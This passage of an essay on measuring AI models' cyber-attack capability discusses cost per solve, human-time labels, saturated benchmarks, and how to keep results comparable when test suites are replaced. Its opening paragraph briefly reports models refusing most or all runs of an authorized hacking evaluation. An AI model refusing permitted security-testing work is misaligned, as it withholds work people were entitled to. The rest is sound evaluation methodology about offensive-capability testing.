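These figures depend on prices and company policy as well as ability. If a provider halves its prices, the cost per solve halves even though the model is the same, so a multi-year series would need a fixed price list or a count of tokens. The study's costs also exclude the computers that ran the challenges. Refusals count as failures, so Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 runs before taking any action. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its runs and scored 9.4%. Both results show what a customer would get, but they don't measure hacking ability.

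Results are much less useful to policy readers without human time as the unit. An official who learns that a model can do a day of expert work can ask how many experts an attacker would otherwise need, or whether people who could never have hired an expert now have an alternative. A score of 22 out of 32 steps doesn't help with either question. To judge how cheap a $1.16 run is, the official needs to know what a person would charge, and therefore how long the person would take. At $100 an hour, $1.16 buys 42 seconds of work. AISI itself still attaches a human time to The Last Ones, but that time is an estimate of 14 or 20 hours, and estimates are the least certain kind of human label.

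### Replacing a suite without breaking the series

Security companies were already changing their tests by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Irregular had released a benchmark in late June that covers running code on a remote machine, gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network. Other companies were building similar ones. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company considered the public benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it benefits from the claim that its agents have outgrown the tests.

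Other evidence supports him on saturation. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* tracks scores on the main version of CyberGym, in which agents reproduce known software flaws. The best single model scored 17.9% when the benchmark launched in June 2025, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%. Some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test, such as descriptions that don't match the flaw, so the difference between 90% and 95% may mean little. depthfirst is another security vendor and is preparing its own replacement for the benchmark. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* likewise describes METR's expanded software suite as nearly saturated, a month after the suite's release.

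Evaluators therefore have to replace their tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how AISI has done so repeatedly since 2023, moving from chat-based questions to CTFs and then to ranges. Whether results stay comparable across a replacement depends on what the evaluator runs at the changeover.

Suppose model P scores 95% on an old suite in 2025, and model Q scores 30% on its replacement in 2026. These scores don't show which model is better unless someone also runs P on the new suite. If P scores 10% there, Q's odds of success are 3.9 times P's. For tasks of equal length and a curve with *β* = 1, Q's horizon is also 3.9 times as long, or nearly two doublings. If P also scores 30%, there has been no measurable progress.

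METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how to arrange the overlap. METR kept most of the old tasks and remeasured some of the earlier models. Because it changed its testing software at the same time, it also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The horizons moved in both directions. For example, o3's fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR could therefore attribute most of the change in the trend to the tasks and to chance. It also ran two older models on the new tasks shortly before their developer withdrew them, after which the comparison would have been impossible.

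METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite because they would have needed different software. It combined their old horizons with the new ones without converting them, which is partly why the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. Both versions of GPT-4 that METR remeasured had much shorter horizons on the new suite. If the three earlier models' horizons had shrunk as much, the long-term trend would have been steeper.

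An evaluator has to run the overlap while older models still solve some of the new tasks and newer models still fail some of the old ones. Waiting can make the results less reliable. METR found that its results became more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of its suite. Secrecy can also prevent the overlap. According to Axios, US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. Classified tasks would stay usable for longer, but outside researchers couldn't link the results to any public series.

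### What a label should record

Every conversion described here is easier if the original label includes the method used to obtain it. The table compares the label for Cybench's longest task with an invented one that a later evaluator could reproduce.

| | Cybench's longest task | An invented timed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 h 54 min | 5 h 20 min, median of six people, counting failures as longer |
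| Year | 2022 | 2026 |
| Reference group | Fastest team in an open contest | Six testers with five to ten years' experience, each working alone; one failed |
| Clock rule | Release to first flag | First access to flag, without breaks; limit of 12 hours |
| Tools | Not recorded | Listed software with version numbers; web search, but no write-ups of the task |
| AI rules | None recorded, but the contest came before ChatGPT | No AI, checked by screen recording |

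In 2028, an evaluator could recruit six similar testers, give them the same software and repeat the second measurement. If the testers were allowed to use AI, the new label would also need to include the model's name and its token budget. Nobody can repeat the first measurement, because the record doesn't show the winning team's size or working hours.
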